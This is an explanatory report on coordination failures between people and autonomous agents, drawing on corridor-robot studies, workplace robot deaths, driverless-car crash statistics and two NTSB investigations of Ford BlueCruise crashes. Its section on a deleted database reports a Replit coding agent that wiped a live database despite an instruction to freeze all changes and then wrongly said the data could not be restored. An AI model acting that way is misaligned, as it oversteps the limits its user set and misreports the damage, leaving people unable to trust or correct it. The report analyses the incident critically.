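# Why miscoordination between humans and autonomous agents causes injury and damage, and what robust ad hoc teamwork would require

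## What are miscoordination and ad hoc teamwork?

Researchers use "miscoordination" to describe partners who share a goal but fail to fit their actions together. For example, a person and a mobile robot meeting for the first time in a narrow corridor both need to get past without colliding. There is room to pass, but they have not agreed who takes which side, and if both move towards the same wall, they may block each other or collide. The robot is an autonomous agent, a machine or program that chooses its own actions in pursuit of a goal. Automated cars and software agents are other examples. Ad hoc teamwork is the research problem of building agents that work well with partners, human or machine, they have never met, without prior arrangements.

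Service robots share the corridors of the computer science department at the University of Texas at Austin with staff and students. Hart, Mirsky and colleagues (2019), in *Unclogging Our Arteries*, report that the most common problem there occurs when a person and a robot should simply pass each other but instead stop and block each other's way. The delay lasts only a few seconds, but the same kind of failure between a pedestrian and a car, or between two aircraft, can kill people.

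### Miscoordination, conflict and component failure

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a Cooperative AI Foundation technical report (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), defines miscoordination as the failure of agents to align their behaviour despite "a mutual and clear objective". Under this definition, the agents must rank outcomes identically, as members of a team do when they win or lose together. Two people who both want a prize that only one can win don't meet this condition, because their goals are symmetric but they rank the outcomes differently.

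Few real partners meet that standard exactly, since even teammates may care who scores the winning point. Hammond and colleagues extend the term to cases where the shared interest is much stronger than the private ones. The person and the robot in the corridor qualify. Two automated cars on the same road also qualify, because a crash would harm both far more than getting ahead would benefit either.

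Conflict, in the same report, is a failure to cooperate among agents whose goals differ. It covers any outcome, from a lawsuit to an exhausted fishery, that could have been better for at least one party without being worse for any other. Miscoordination and conflict need different remedies. Partners who have identical goals and can talk can coordinate easily if one announces what it will do and the rest adapt, since nobody has a reason to lie or deviate. When goals differ, the others can't simply rely on an announcement because it may be a bluff.

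Miscoordination also differs from component failure, in which a sensor misses the person or a brake does not hold. Safety engineering developed around component failures, and Leveson (2026) argues in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* that it has focused on them too heavily. A growing number of losses come from interactions among parts that all work as their designers intended. At Shell's Moerdijk chemical plant in the Netherlands in 2014, a protection system closed a line to keep liquid out of the flare. This also trapped gas, and the pressure rose faster than the relief devices could release it. The reactor exploded even though all the protective devices had worked as intended. Leveson's category is wider than miscoordination because it includes parts without goals, such as valves, but in both cases testing each part alone will not reveal the danger.

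Accidents often mix the three. In Leveson's account of the Texas City refinery explosion, alarms and level sensors did not work, the control board gave operators inaccurate information, and management put short-term profit ahead of process safety.

The mid-air collision near Überlingen in southern Germany on 1 July 2002 is closer to the corridor example. It destroyed a Boeing 757 and a Tupolev Tu-154 and killed 71 people, according to *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, the German accident investigation agency. Both aircraft carried a collision-avoidance system that tells one crew to climb and the other to descend. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that the 757 crew followed its instruction to descend. The Tupolev's system told its crew to climb, but the air traffic controller told them to descend, and they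 followed the controller. Both aircraft descended because each crew obeyed a different recognisable authority.

Miscoordination only partly caused the collision. The controller also noticed the converging aircraft too late. RVS's *Tu154M and B757, midair collision, near Überlingen, Lake Constance, Germany, July 2002* adds that the controller was covering two workstations some metres apart and that there was trouble with the usual telephone link.

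### The corridor as a coordination game

In game theory, the corridor encounter is a simple game. The robot and the person each keep to their own right or left, and they pass safely if both keep right or both keep left. C is the loss to each of them from a collision. The first number in each cell is the robot's payoff and the second is the person's.

| | Person keeps right | Person keeps left |
|---|---|---|
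| Robot keeps right | 0, 0 | −C, −C |
| Robot keeps left | −C, −C | 0, 0 |

This is a coordination game with two equally good outcomes, and in each of them neither walker could do better by switching sides alone. If both choose at random, they collide half the time. They can avoid this with a convention, which is one of several equally good ways to coordinate their actions and works only if all partners follow the same one. Driving on the left and driving on the right are familiar examples.

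Individual skill does not solve this problem. In a two-player game of pure competition, a player can use a strategy that guarantees at least a certain result whatever the opponent does, so a designer can perfect the player without knowing whom it will face. In the corridor, neither keeping right nor keeping left guarantees a good result, because the outcome also depends on which side the partner chooses.

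Hammond and colleagues illustrated this with two copies of GPT-3.5, a language model now several generations old. They fine-tuned one on American driving rules, which tell drivers to pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and the other on Indian rules, which tell them to pull over to the left. In simulated traffic, the specialised pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 runs, compared with 2 of 40 for unspecialised models. The result shows that training each agent more thoroughly for its own setting can make the pair worse at coordinating. The 77.5% failure rate doesn't estimate how often such conflicts occur on roads, because the experimenters deliberately gave the models conflicting rules.

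Pedestrian conventions are looser than traffic law. In *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026) had 45 people walk back and forth along a two-metre-wide laboratory corridor while a slow wheeled robot came the other way. The person and robot passed on the customary side in 69% of encounters. This rose to 81% and 76% under the two control programs that gave no sign of which side the robot would take, where the person in effect decided. People clearly had a habit, but around one in four or five of those encounters went against it.

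Following the habit was also not enough for a smooth pass. A third program picked its side at random and steered there early. Even though the side was arbitrary, this early signal helped walkers secure a comfortable clearance about 1.2 seconds before their closest approach, compared with 0.3 seconds under a program that only avoided collisions.

A stranger must be able to understand the signal. Hart and colleagues programmed their robot to move to its left, whereas pedestrians in North America usually pass on the right. In preliminary tests, the person and the robot got in each other's way every time. The experimenters then added blinking turn signals, but all 11 people who met the robot still came within a metre of it, the distance at which its software makes it stop. When the robot instead had a screen showing a head that turned towards the intended side, 8 of 16 people came that close.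 The groups were small, and each person met the robot once.

A companion study without robots suggests why. In a busy campus hallway, two researchers walked towards strangers while looking either where they were going or the opposite way. Bumps, brushes and last-moment sidesteps occurred in 30% of encounters when gaze matched direction and in 49% when it did not. The difference is only just statistically significant by the usual standard, but it fits the robot experiment. People use each other's gaze as well as conventions to decide which way to pass, and a robot without a face has no gaze to read.

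### How sure must the robot be?

The robot has a third option, which is to stop. Let s be the cost of stopping, such as the seconds lost, and suppose for the moment that a person can always walk safely around a stationary robot. Let q be the chance that the robot and the person choose colliding sides if the robot keeps moving. Moving then costs q × C on average and stopping costs s. Moving is worthwhile only when

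q × C < s, or equivalently q < s/C.

With s = 1 and C = 10,000, the threshold is one in 10,000. A robot that predicts the person's side correctly 99% of the time has q = 0.01, which is 100 times the threshold. If it moves, its expected loss from wrong predictions is 100, and it saves only 1. Unless it can identify encounters in which its error rate is below one in 10,000, it should stop every time. At the rates Goyal and colleagues observed, a robot that always committed to the customary side would start with q near 0.2, about 2,000 times the threshold.

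Two simplifications limit how useful this calculation is to a designer. The first is that it treats the encounter as a single, irrevocable choice. Walkers watch each other and correct, and most wrong first guesses end in a sidestep. The relevant q is the chance of a collision after all such corrections, which depends on speed, distance and how quickly each side can react. The second is that it uses a fixed ratio between the harm of a collision and the harm of a stop, although this ratio varies just as widely. The robot in the study by Goyal and colleagues moved at no more than 0.33 metres per second, and a bump from it would do far less harm than one from a forklift truck. If a collision were only 20 times as bad as a stop, the robot could tolerate an error rate of 5%.

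The second simplification, that a stop ends the danger, is harder to defend, although it often holds among people. *Would You Mind Me if I Pass by You?* (2022) describes how pedestrians pass each other in a narrow corridor. They usually step aside, and in the rare case where both stay on the same side, one stops to let the other by and both understand why.

Robots' pauses are less clear. *Walking with Robots* (Brown, Pelikan and Broth, 2026) analyses six hours of video of cleaning robots at a European airport. In one clip, a robot halts directly in the path of two groups of travellers, who halt too. For a few seconds, the travellers cannot tell whether the robot is giving way or stuck. When they start to walk around it, the robot also sets off and moves into the new path of a woman and child. The woman has to pull the child along to get clear.

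The calculation can include this. If h is the chance of a collision after the robot stops, stopping costs s + h × C, and moving is better whenever q < h + s/C. With h at one in 1,000 and the earlier costs, the threshold rises from 0.0001 to 0.0011. Nearly all of the new threshold comes from the ambiguity of the stop, which makes stopping worse without making moving any safer. A designer may therefore gain more from making the stop easy to understand than from improving the robot's predictions.

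### The ad hoc teamwork problem

Partners who share a convention or a well-understood signal can solve the corridor problem. Ad hoc teamwork is the problem of what an agent should do when it cannot count on sharing one. Stone, Kaminka and colleagues (2010) named the problem and gave its standard statement in *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams*. They ask the reader to imagine walking through a park in a foreign country when a cyclist falls and is badly hurt. Several strangers run to help. Somebody should call an ambulance, somebody should check the victim's breathing, and somebody should look for a doctor. Nobody knows who has a phone or first-aid training, and not everyone speaks the same language.

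Stone and colleagues challenged the field to create an agent able to "efficiently and robustly collaborate with previously unknown teammates" on tasks to which each of them can contribute. Such an agent needs to judge what its partners can do, what they know, and how they will react to its own actions. Bystanders, for example, will respond differently to someone who calmly takes a victim's pulse than to someone who starts screaming. Stone and colleagues expected the need for such agents to grow as machines stayed in service longer. Rescue robots from different countries might meet at an earthquake site, or a new trading program might have to work with old ones that nobody can alter any more.

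Three assumptions define this form of the problem. First, the partners had no chance to coordinate beforehand. Second, each partner can contribute, meaning that it belongs to at least one possible team that performs the task adequately. Third, their goals align perfectly, as when everyone in the park wants only to help the victim.

*A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) keeps the first two conditions and loosens the third. Partners may have private aims, such as a footballer's bonus for goals, as long as these do not work against the common task. The survey also states that the agent has no control over its partners, a condition the original challenge left mostly implicit. The agent can influence what they do, but it cannot reprogram them or impose a protocol on them.

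Zero-shot coordination, a closely related term, broadly means coordinating with a new partner without having practiced together. Mirsky and colleagues treat it as a special case of ad hoc teamwork in which all agents receive identical rewards and the agent may not adapt during the encounter. Much of the interest in it comes from a problem with self-play, in which agents train with copies of themselves and then often perform poorly with strangers.

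### The formal model, and where people depart from it

Nigam (2026), in *Collaborative Decision-Making in Ad Hoc Teams*, formulates the problem for a team in which the designer controls only one agent, the learner. At each step the world is in some state x, the learner takes an action a, and the partners take actions b. The world then moves to a new state x′ with probability P(x′ | x, a, b), and the whole team receives a single reward R. Each partner follows a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The partners' policies, written together as π(b | x), are fixed and unknown to the learner. The designer must find the policy for the learner that maximizes the expected total reward, with later rewards counting for somewhat less than earlier ones.

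If the learner did know π, the partners would in effect become part of the scenery. Averaging over what they might do gives

P*(x′ | x, a) = Σ π(b | x) × P(x′ | x, a, b), summed over all b,

and what remains is an ordinary decision problem for a single agent, of a kind that standard methods can solve. The whole difficulty of ad hoc teamwork, on this account, lies in not knowing π. The corridor's q is one of its consequences. If π puts the chance that this person keeps right at 0.8, a robot that keeps right faces q = 0.2.

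An agent can influence a partner whose policy is fixed, because the partner responds to what it sees. Stone and colleagues describe a game in which a "teacher" and a "learner" take turns pulling one of three slot-machine arms. The teacher knows what each arm pays on average. The learner does not, cannot reach the best arm, and always pulls whichever of the other two has paid best so far. The teacher therefore has to choose between pulling the best arm for its immediate payoff and pulling a worse one to show the learner a result that may change its next choice.

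People only partly fit the model. It assumes no prior coordination, but pedestrians bring helpful habits, such as keeping right, that a designer can build in. Their ability is less dependable. In a second study by Goyal and colleagues, 45 other people walked the corridor while listening to a recorded passage and answering questions about it on a phone. They walked at 0.96 metres per second, compared with 1.11 for the undistracted group. A capable partner may become distracted at any moment. Nigam allows for partners who play their part badly and for humans who are biased towards their own goals. The travellers at the airport, for example, wanted to reach a gate and had not agreed to work with a floor cleaner.

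People probably break the assumption of a fixed policy more thoroughly than the others. At an airport café, Brown and colleagues filmed a robot heading for a gap between two people in a queue. The people moved apart to let it through, but it stopped. One of them widened the gap. After waiting longer, the robot turned and went around the queue, so a third person had to step out of its way. These people were revising their idea of the robot as they watched it, and they may well treat the next one differently. Mirsky and colleagues list partners who learn during the encounter among the field's open problems. With one exception that they name, the methods they surveyed were not built for such partners. An agent working with people who learn must predict both what they will do next and how they will adapt to its behaviour.

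## What does the record of injuries and damage show?

None of the main US databases of robot injuries and automated-car crashes has a code for miscoordination. To estimate how much harm it causes, researchers have to start from broader counts, such as all workplace deaths involving robots, and work out from short descriptions what went wrong between the person and the machine. The workplace counts show that robots kill and injure people, most often near a stationary machine. The one driverless car service that publishes its mileage crashes far less often than human drivers. In serious rear-end crashes involving a driverless car, the other vehicle has usually run into it.

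### Deaths and injuries at work

Deaths are the best-documented workplace cases. Layne (2023), in *Robot‐related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, searched a national census of fatal work injuries for words such as "robot", "cobot" and "driverless", then read each match to confirm that a robot was involved. The search found 41 deaths in 26 years. In 32 of them, a robot moving under its own power hit the worker. At least 24 happened during maintenance. Of the 17 descriptions that specify the work, 12 concern clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or tracing a fault.

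Maintenance is dangerous because it removes the separation that makes an industrial robot safe. In normal production, a cage or fence keeps people out of reach, so the robot doesn't need a partner model, an estimate of what a partner knows, can do, wants and will do next. A technician who steps inside shares space with a machine that may be unable to take a person into account. In 1984, the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health investigated its first robot-related death. The worker had entered a die-casting cell without shutting off the power, and the robot's arm struck them.

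Sanders, Şener and Chen (2024) studied nonfatal injuries in *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, using severe-injury reports held by OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator. They identified 77 robot accidents between 2015 and 2022. Stationary robots caused 66 injuries, mainly amputated fingers and fractures of the head and torso. Mobile robots caused 27, mainly fractures of the legs and feet. Sanders and colleagues therefore call for guards and collision-avoidance systems that can detect individual extremities, since a system that recognises only a whole person may miss a hand.

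Most robot injuries are much milder. In *Robot‐Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026), three reviewers read each of the 2,399 claims that matched a keyword search and found that 1,076 involved a robot. About 85% of these led to no more than medical treatment and a week off work. Six claims for permanent total disability made up nearly half of the $8.3 million total cost.

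| | US deaths, 1992–2017 | US severe accidents, 2015–2022 | Ohio claims, 2001–2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 41 | 77 | 1,076 |
| Stationary robot | 34 | 54 | 937 |
| Mobile robot | 7 | 23 | 64 |
| Unknown | 0 | 0 | 75 |

Mobile robots account for 30% of the severe accidents but only 6% of the Ohio claims. This difference may have more to do with the years covered than with how dangerous mobile robots are, because the Ohio data go back to 2001, when fewer of them were in use.

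In the Ohio study, 75.7% of claims involved "collaborative" robots, a category much broader than robots designed to work beside people. It covers applications such as assembly, material handling, inspection and welding. The reviewers had only one to three sentences about each injury. In 55% of claims they could not tell whether the robot was in a cage, and in 33% they could not tell whether it had power.

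Many of the claims also have little to do with coordination. In 202 of them, the robot had no power. Overexertion accounts for 222 claims, including some from workers who strained their backs lifting robot parts. The 75.7% figure is reasonable evidence that people often work close to robots when they get hurt, but it can't show that a failure to work together caused the injury.

Temporary-help agencies employed 114 of the claimants, 98 of whom were working in manufacturing. Suresh and colleagues note that temporary workers often lack safety training and don't know the workplace. This makes them the closest example in the data to partners meeting for the first time. But nobody knows how many temporary workers in Ohio spend time near robots, so we can't tell from the claims whether they are at higher risk than permanent staff.

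Yearly claims fell by 51% over the two decades, and claims for longer absences fell by 61%. Suresh and colleagues suggest that new safety standards may have contributed, but they could not calculate injury rates because they lacked reliable employee counts for all employers. The decline could also reflect a smaller insured workforce or a growing reluctance to file. In manufacturing, claims dropped from 68 in 2001 to 23 in 2020, the first year of the pandemic.

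Deaths, however, did not fall. Layne counted 19 in the first 13 years and 22 in the next 13. Over roughly the same period, yearly installations of industrial robots worldwide rose from about 50,000 to 400,000, so deaths per robot have probably declined. Neither study can establish how the risk per hour spent near a robot changed.

### A death during a test run

The death of a 63-year-old worker on 29 March 2018 shows how an accident of this kind develops. OSHA's accident record 104653.015 is the sole source for The Machine Record's *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm*, an entry in a public register of robot incidents. It gives this sequence:

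1. The worker entered a robotic cell to troubleshoot and adjust a sensor.
2. After adjusting it, the worker told the robot's operator to restart the equipment, so as to watch it move and confirm that the problem was fixed.
3. The worker watched the cell's three robots complete two cycles without incident.
4. During the third cycle, the worker entered the pod of one of the robots.
5. The robot moved down, struck the worker's head and pushed it onto a jig. A probe on the jig pierced the worker's skull.

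The account does not describe any part failing after the restart. The worker knew the robots were running because the worker had asked for them to run. The reason the worker went in is unknown. After two uneventful cycles, the worker may have thought the movement was predictable, or may have needed a closer look at something. The account also leaves out whether a gate or light curtain should have stopped the robot and whether the operator could see into the pod.

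Whether this was miscoordination depends on which partners are meant. The worker and the operator shared a goal and a plan, but the plan no longer held once the worker moved into the robot's path. If the operator did not know about that move, the two miscoordinated. The case for counting the robot as a partner is weaker, because it was apparently only repeating a programmed cycle and so hardly chose its own actions.

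For non-routine work on industrial robots, Layne recommends shutting off the power completely and locking it out so that nobody can restore it. This would have protected the worker during the sensor adjustment but not during the test, because the robots had to move for the worker to see whether the repair had worked.

A death on 2 December 2024 is a clearer example. SAFTENG's *Relied on Robot Cage Door Interlock* describes how an 18-year-old entered a robot's enclosure to clean a sensor. Sensors at the entrance stopped the robot as he went in. A coworker, unaware that he was still inside, then reset the machine from the control panel, and the robot killed him. The coworker restarted the robot because the two men no longer shared an understanding of the situation. A sensor that covered the inside of the enclosure as well as its entrance might have prevented the restart.

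In both deaths, the most important misunderstanding may have been between two people, with the robot acting on the resulting instructions. Making a robot better at predicting the person in front of it would not necessarily help if whoever instructs it is wrong about where that person is.

### Crashes of driverless cars

Road data, unlike the workplace data, allow a comparison of rates. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is the latest independent comparison, and comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation. It uses the crash reports that federal regulators have required from operators of automated vehicles since 2021. Those reports include contacts so minor that few human drivers would tell the police about them. To make the comparison fair, the researchers read the crash descriptions and judged that a reasonable person would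 or might have reported 22% of 736 crashes on public roads.

Only Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service, publishes the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the company's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles without a human driver. Smart Cities Dive reports the resulting rate as 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same four cities. Waymo's rate was 68% lower overall. The reduction ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, but in Austin the rate was 4% higher than for human drivers, based on a small sample.

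Waymo's own, more recent figures cover 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026. The company calculates that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries. Waymo chose the methods, but the federal crash reports behind the calculation are public, and the IIHS result is in the same direction.

Rear-end crashes offer the best available evidence of how often another driver's action came first, because it is usually clear which vehicle ran into which. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, examined rear-end crashes that caused an injury, a tow or an airbag deployment, and included every company that reports to the regulator. Human drivers strike other vehicles as often as they are struck, so their ratio of striking to struck is 1. For driverless cars the ratio was 0.121 (95% confidence interval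 0.05 to 0.23), which means other vehicles ran into driverless cars about eight times for every time a driverless car ran into one of them.

This does not prove that the following driver was to blame. A car that brakes abruptly for no visible reason can cause another car to hit it from behind. Jang checked for this by looking at how often the struck car had already stopped. In rear-end crashes, struck driverless cars were stationary 52% of the time and struck human-driven cars 65%, and Jang concludes that the data do not show the bias. But this check is weak, because a car hit while still braking isn't stationary, so abrupt braking could explain the lower figure for driverless cars.

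The rates calculated by Teoh and colleagues are more informative. Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did, and were rear-ended 40% less often. If driverless cars regularly confused the drivers behind them, we would expect them to be rear-ended more often than human drivers. Some crashes may still have happened because a driver expected the car in front to keep going, but the fleet-wide rates show no sign that such surprises outweigh whatever else makes these cars less likely to be hit.

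Jang found that in same-direction sideswipes, the driverless car was standing still in 65% of cases, compared with 6% for human-driven cars in the same position. Some of the driverless cars had probably stopped for passengers. Others may have stopped as a fallback, the action an agent takes when it has too little confidence in its predictions, but the crash data do not show why each car had stopped. As with the airport cleaning robot, stopping is not always safe.

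Counting crashes by initial cause can also miss harm that an automated car adds. Teoh and colleagues describe a crash in which another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car then dragged the pedestrian, probably making the injuries worse. A count by initial cause would assign this crash to the other driver.

These results also exclude partial driving automation, in which the system steers and controls speed while the human driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. IIHS treats partial automation as a separate risk because supervising it is monotonous and many drivers trust it too much. Crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise system belong to this group, so Waymo's record is not evidence that such systems are safe.

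### A deleted database

Evidence about software agents consists mainly of accounts of single incidents. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an application with a coding agent made by Replit. According to his public posts, the agent deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, despite an instruction to freeze all changes. The agent then told Lemkin that the data could not be restored, but he recovered it. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, acknowledged the deletion and announced that the company would automatically keep development databases separate from live ones.

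Lemkin and the agent were working towards the same result, a functioning application with its data intact, so the case meets the first condition for miscoordination. It is less clear that the damage happened because they failed to fit their actions together. One test is whether it would still have happened if each side had had the other's information. The coworker who restarted the robot in December 2024 would presumably have waited if he had known that someone was inside. Replit's agent, however, already had an explicit instruction to change nothing and acted against it, which looks more like a failure of one component, the agent.

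The way the work was set up still involved some miscoordination. Lemkin relied on the instruction to protect the live data, while the agent kept the access it needed to delete them. Like a cage around an industrial robot, Masad's remedy blocks the harmful action, so safety does not depend on the agent correctly understanding what it may do.

Other cases would get a different result under the same test. If a user asks an agent to "clean up old files" and the agent deletes an archive that the user wanted to keep, both have acted sensibly on different ideas of what "old" means. This is miscoordination in the full sense, but the commands and the damage could be the same as in a case of disobedience, so a log of the commands alone could not distinguish the two.

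### What the records leave out

The most basic gap in the record is exposure, meaning how many people were near the machines and for how long. Without it, a count of injuries doesn't measure risk. Companies that operate automated vehicles must report crashes to the regulator but not miles driven, so there is no crash rate for any driverless service except Waymo's. For workplaces, even the number of employees is uncertain, and nobody records the hours they spend within a robot's reach.

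The descriptions, which the companies write themselves, are also too short and sometimes slanted. Jang had a language model sort the crash descriptions and compared the results with the coded fields in the same reports. In 237 of the 512 cases where a field named a police agency, the description did not mention the police. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact indicated that the driverless car had struck the other vehicle, but the model identified only 7 of these from the text, even though Jang had instructed it to ignore fault. Jang therefore based the rear-end ratio on the coded fields. Anyone who looks for miscoordination in the descriptions will face the same slant, with no coded field to check against.

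Changes in how officials describe accidents can look like changes in the accidents themselves. The share of deaths whose descriptions mention maintenance rose from 42% in the first half of Layne's period to 73% in the second. Maintenance may have become more dangerous, but the census also began allowing much longer descriptions in 2011. Layne treats all such shares as minimum estimates and thinks the keyword search probably missed some deaths.

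The coding systems were designed for other purposes. The one Layne worked with had no code exclusively for robots and none for what a robot and a worker expected of each other. Its categories describe the physical event, for example "caught in running equipment or machinery". OSHA's *Accident Search Results* for the word "robot" give each accident's date, industry code and one-line title, and mark whether someone died. Of the 20 accidents listed between January 2019 and February 2024, nine are marked as deaths, including one titled "Employee Dies Of Natural Causes".

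To classify an accident as miscoordination, an investigator would need to establish what each partner believed about the other just before it happened. The December 2024 case can be classified only because its entry describes the coworker as "unaware." Most entries lack such detail, so nobody can responsibly estimate what percentage of robot injuries miscoordination causes. The Ohio data do give a loose upper limit. In at least 19% of the claims, the robot had no power and so could not act, which leaves at most 81% that could be failures between a person and a robot.

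### Does automation prevent more injuries than it causes?

Automation may still prevent more injuries than it causes, in which case focusing on its accidents could do harm by slowing it down. The evidence supports the first claim for Waymo. By the company's calculation, its cars avoided 841 injury crashes and had about 180. Even if miscoordination had caused all 180, the cars would have prevented far more injury crashes than they caused. The IIHS comparison makes it unlikely that this result is an artefact of Waymo's methods. The result may not hold for other companies, cars with partial automation, or freeways, which both comparisons left out.

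The evidence from workplaces is thinner. Suresh and colleagues cite a German study by Gihleb and colleagues that linked exposure to robots to a 4% fall in the physical intensity of jobs and a 5% fall in disability. They also cite international research in which injury rates in developing countries rose in the first years after industries introduced robots and fell later. Records of robot injuries can't show whether robots prevent more harm than they cause, because they leave out the injuries that robots prevent, such as back injuries avoided when a robot does the lifting.

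The net benefit is a good argument for using the machines, but some of the remaining injuries may still be avoidable. Waymo reports 2 injury crashes involving only its own car, compared with the 72 it would expect from human drivers, and 15 between vehicles at intersections, compared with 404. The reduction is much smaller for front-to-rear crashes, with 88 compared with 169, and these now make up almost half of all its injury crashes. Waymo's cars rarely run into the vehicle ahead, so most of these crashes probably involve a human driver hitting the car from behind. Better driving by the automated car alone can prevent only some of them, because they also depend on what the person behind sees and expects.

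## What goes wrong when partners know different things?

Partners who share a task usually divide it up, and each acts on a belief about what the other has seen or will handle. This goes wrong when a belief is false and nobody checks it. The coworker who reset the robot in December 2024 believed the enclosure was empty, and the young man inside presumably believed the robot would stay stopped. A shout from either might have prevented his death.

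Partners can lack several kinds of knowledge, and each gap needs a different remedy. Either partner may miss a fact about the world, such as a car stopped in the lane ahead. A person may not know what mode a machine is in, meaning which of several sets of rules it is currently following, or what it cannot do in that mode. Either partner may also misjudge the other's state, such as whether a driver is watching the road. A better sensor may detect the stopped car, but it won't show the driver which obstacles the system ignores.

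### Two crashes with BlueCruise

BlueCruise, Ford's partial driving automation system, lets drivers take their hands off the wheel at up to 80 mph on certain mapped highways, but they must keep watching the road. *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), examines two crashes in early 2024. In each, a 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E in hands-free mode hit a stationary vehicle at night. The crashes killed three people. The cars' recorders showed no braking or evasive steering by the driver or the system before either impact.

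The first crash happened in San Antonio, Texas, at 9:48 p.m. on 24 February. The Ford was travelling at 74.7 mph in the centre lane of Interstate 10, where the limit was 70, when it hit a Honda CR-V stopped in the lane. The Honda's driver died. The road was straight and lit, with a clear view of the Honda for about 1,300 feet, or 12 seconds at the Ford's speed. Another driver had steered around the Honda shortly before.

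The Ford's driver told police that he had been following directions to a charging station. A camera on the steering column recorded where he looked in the last five seconds:

| Seconds before impact | Driver's gaze | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| 5.0 to 3.6 | Central screen | 1.4 s |
| 3.6 to 3.2 | Road | 0.4 s |
| 3.2 to 1.6 | Central screen | 1.6 s |
| 1.6 to 1.2 | Road | 0.4 s |
| 1.2 to 0.2 | Central screen | 1.0 s |
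| 0.2 to 0 | Road | 0.2 s |

He looked at the road for one second out of five. The driver monitor alerted a driver only after five continuous seconds of looking away, and a 0.2-second glance at the road reset the timer. The monitor had alerted him 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the crash. During the last five seconds it gave no alert and recorded him as attentive, with medium to high confidence.

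The second crash happened in Philadelphia at 3:16 a.m. on 3 March. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane of Interstate 95, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. The Ford hit the Elantra at 72.4 mph in a 45 mph work zone and pushed it into the Prius. The crash killed the Prius driver, who was standing beside the Elantra, and the Elantra driver, who was getting out.

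This time the monitor recorded the Ford driver's gaze as on the road for the full five seconds and rated her attentive with high confidence. A photograph from the same camera, taken two seconds before impact, shows her holding a dark object, probably a phone, near the top of the steering wheel. When NTSB investigators had another person look at a phone in the same position in a Mach-E, the monitor consistently classified his gaze as on the road.

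### What each side got wrong

In the NTSB's interpretation, both drivers relied on the car to deal with whatever was ahead. But above 65 mph, Ford's cruise control is designed not to slow down for vehicles that its sensors have never detected moving. Ford chose this limit because a sign or bridge can register as a stopped car at long range, and braking unnecessarily endangers the traffic behind. The owner's manual warns that cruise control is not a collision-avoidance system, but it does not mention the 65 mph limit.

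The cars also had a separate emergency braking system, which was switched on in both crashes. According to the manual, it works up to the car's maximum speed, though less well at night. Ford told investigators it would not expect current systems of this type to detect a stationary vehicle with enough confidence to brake at night and at highway speed. In Philadelphia, the sensors registered the stationary Elantra only 0.4 seconds before impact, with a confidence of 0 on a scale of 0 to 5, and the system needed a 5 to brake.

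The car's partner model was also wrong, since it classed both drivers as attentive. Either error alone might have done no harm, because an attentive driver could have steered around the Honda, and a car able to brake for it could have made up for a distracted driver. But a correct estimate of the driver's attention would not have been enough to stop the car in time, because BlueCruise responds to distraction with increasingly urgent alerts and begins to slow the car only if the driver ignores them all.

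The drivers' beliefs are harder to establish than the monitor's output. The NTSB could not interview either driver and inferred their reliance on the system mainly from their behaviour. The San Antonio driver told Ford that he had definitely been paying attention. The investigators ruled out inexperience in his case because he had bought the car new, driven it more than 11,000 miles and seemed to know the system well.

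Experience may even have made the problem worse. Suppose the car fails to slow down only when it approaches a stationary vehicle at high speed, and that this is one in every 1,000 situations in which it should slow down. After 500 such situations, about 61% of drivers (0.999⁵⁰⁰) would have seen the car perform perfectly and learned nothing about the case in which it fails. The numbers are invented, but the NTSB describes the same process, in which drivers come to trust a system in familiar conditions, such as a straight road with little traffic, and stop paying attention there.

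A driver may see an obstacle and still not react, expecting the automation to respond to it. The NTSB cites 2018 research by Victor and colleagues on this problem, and an IIHS survey of owners of partially automated cars from three manufacturers. The share of owners who were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving ranged from 12% to 52%, depending on the manufacturer.

### How far miscoordination explains the crashes

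Sharing information between the driver and the car might well have prevented the San Antonio crash. The Ford's driver would have had a strong reason to look up if he had known that the car would not slow down for the Honda, and the monitor could have warned him again if it had added his glances together. But a lack of information can't be the whole explanation, because he had received two alerts in half a minute and gone back to the screen each time. Police found no sign that he was drunk. The Honda's driver had about four times the blood alcohol level at which Texas law presumes impairment, which may be why the Honda was stopped there.

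The Philadelphia crash is a much weaker example. NTSB estimates that the Ford driver's blood alcohol was between 0.14 and 0.19 grams per decilitre, about twice the legal standard of 0.08, and cannabis may have impaired her further. She might not have reacted in time even if she had understood the car perfectly. Because she was speeding, she had a clear view of the Elantra for at most about five seconds, instead of nearly eight at the posted limit, and another car that swerved out of the lane ahead of her may have shortened this further. NTSB's probable cause is that she failed to respond because she was impaired, and distracted because she relied too much on the automation. It lists her speeding, and Ford's failure to prevent it, as contributing factors.

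Ford built the monitor to detect only distraction, so it could not have identified the impairment. NTSB therefore repeated an earlier recommendation that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, require all new vehicles to have systems that detect alcohol impairment and can prevent or limit driving.

The new recommendations address both sides of the misunderstanding. NTSB asked Ford to make three changes to the monitor in new vehicles:

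- warn drivers about short glances away that add up over a longer period
- distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone held in front of it
- time the alerts to keep drivers' eyes off the road as briefly as possible.

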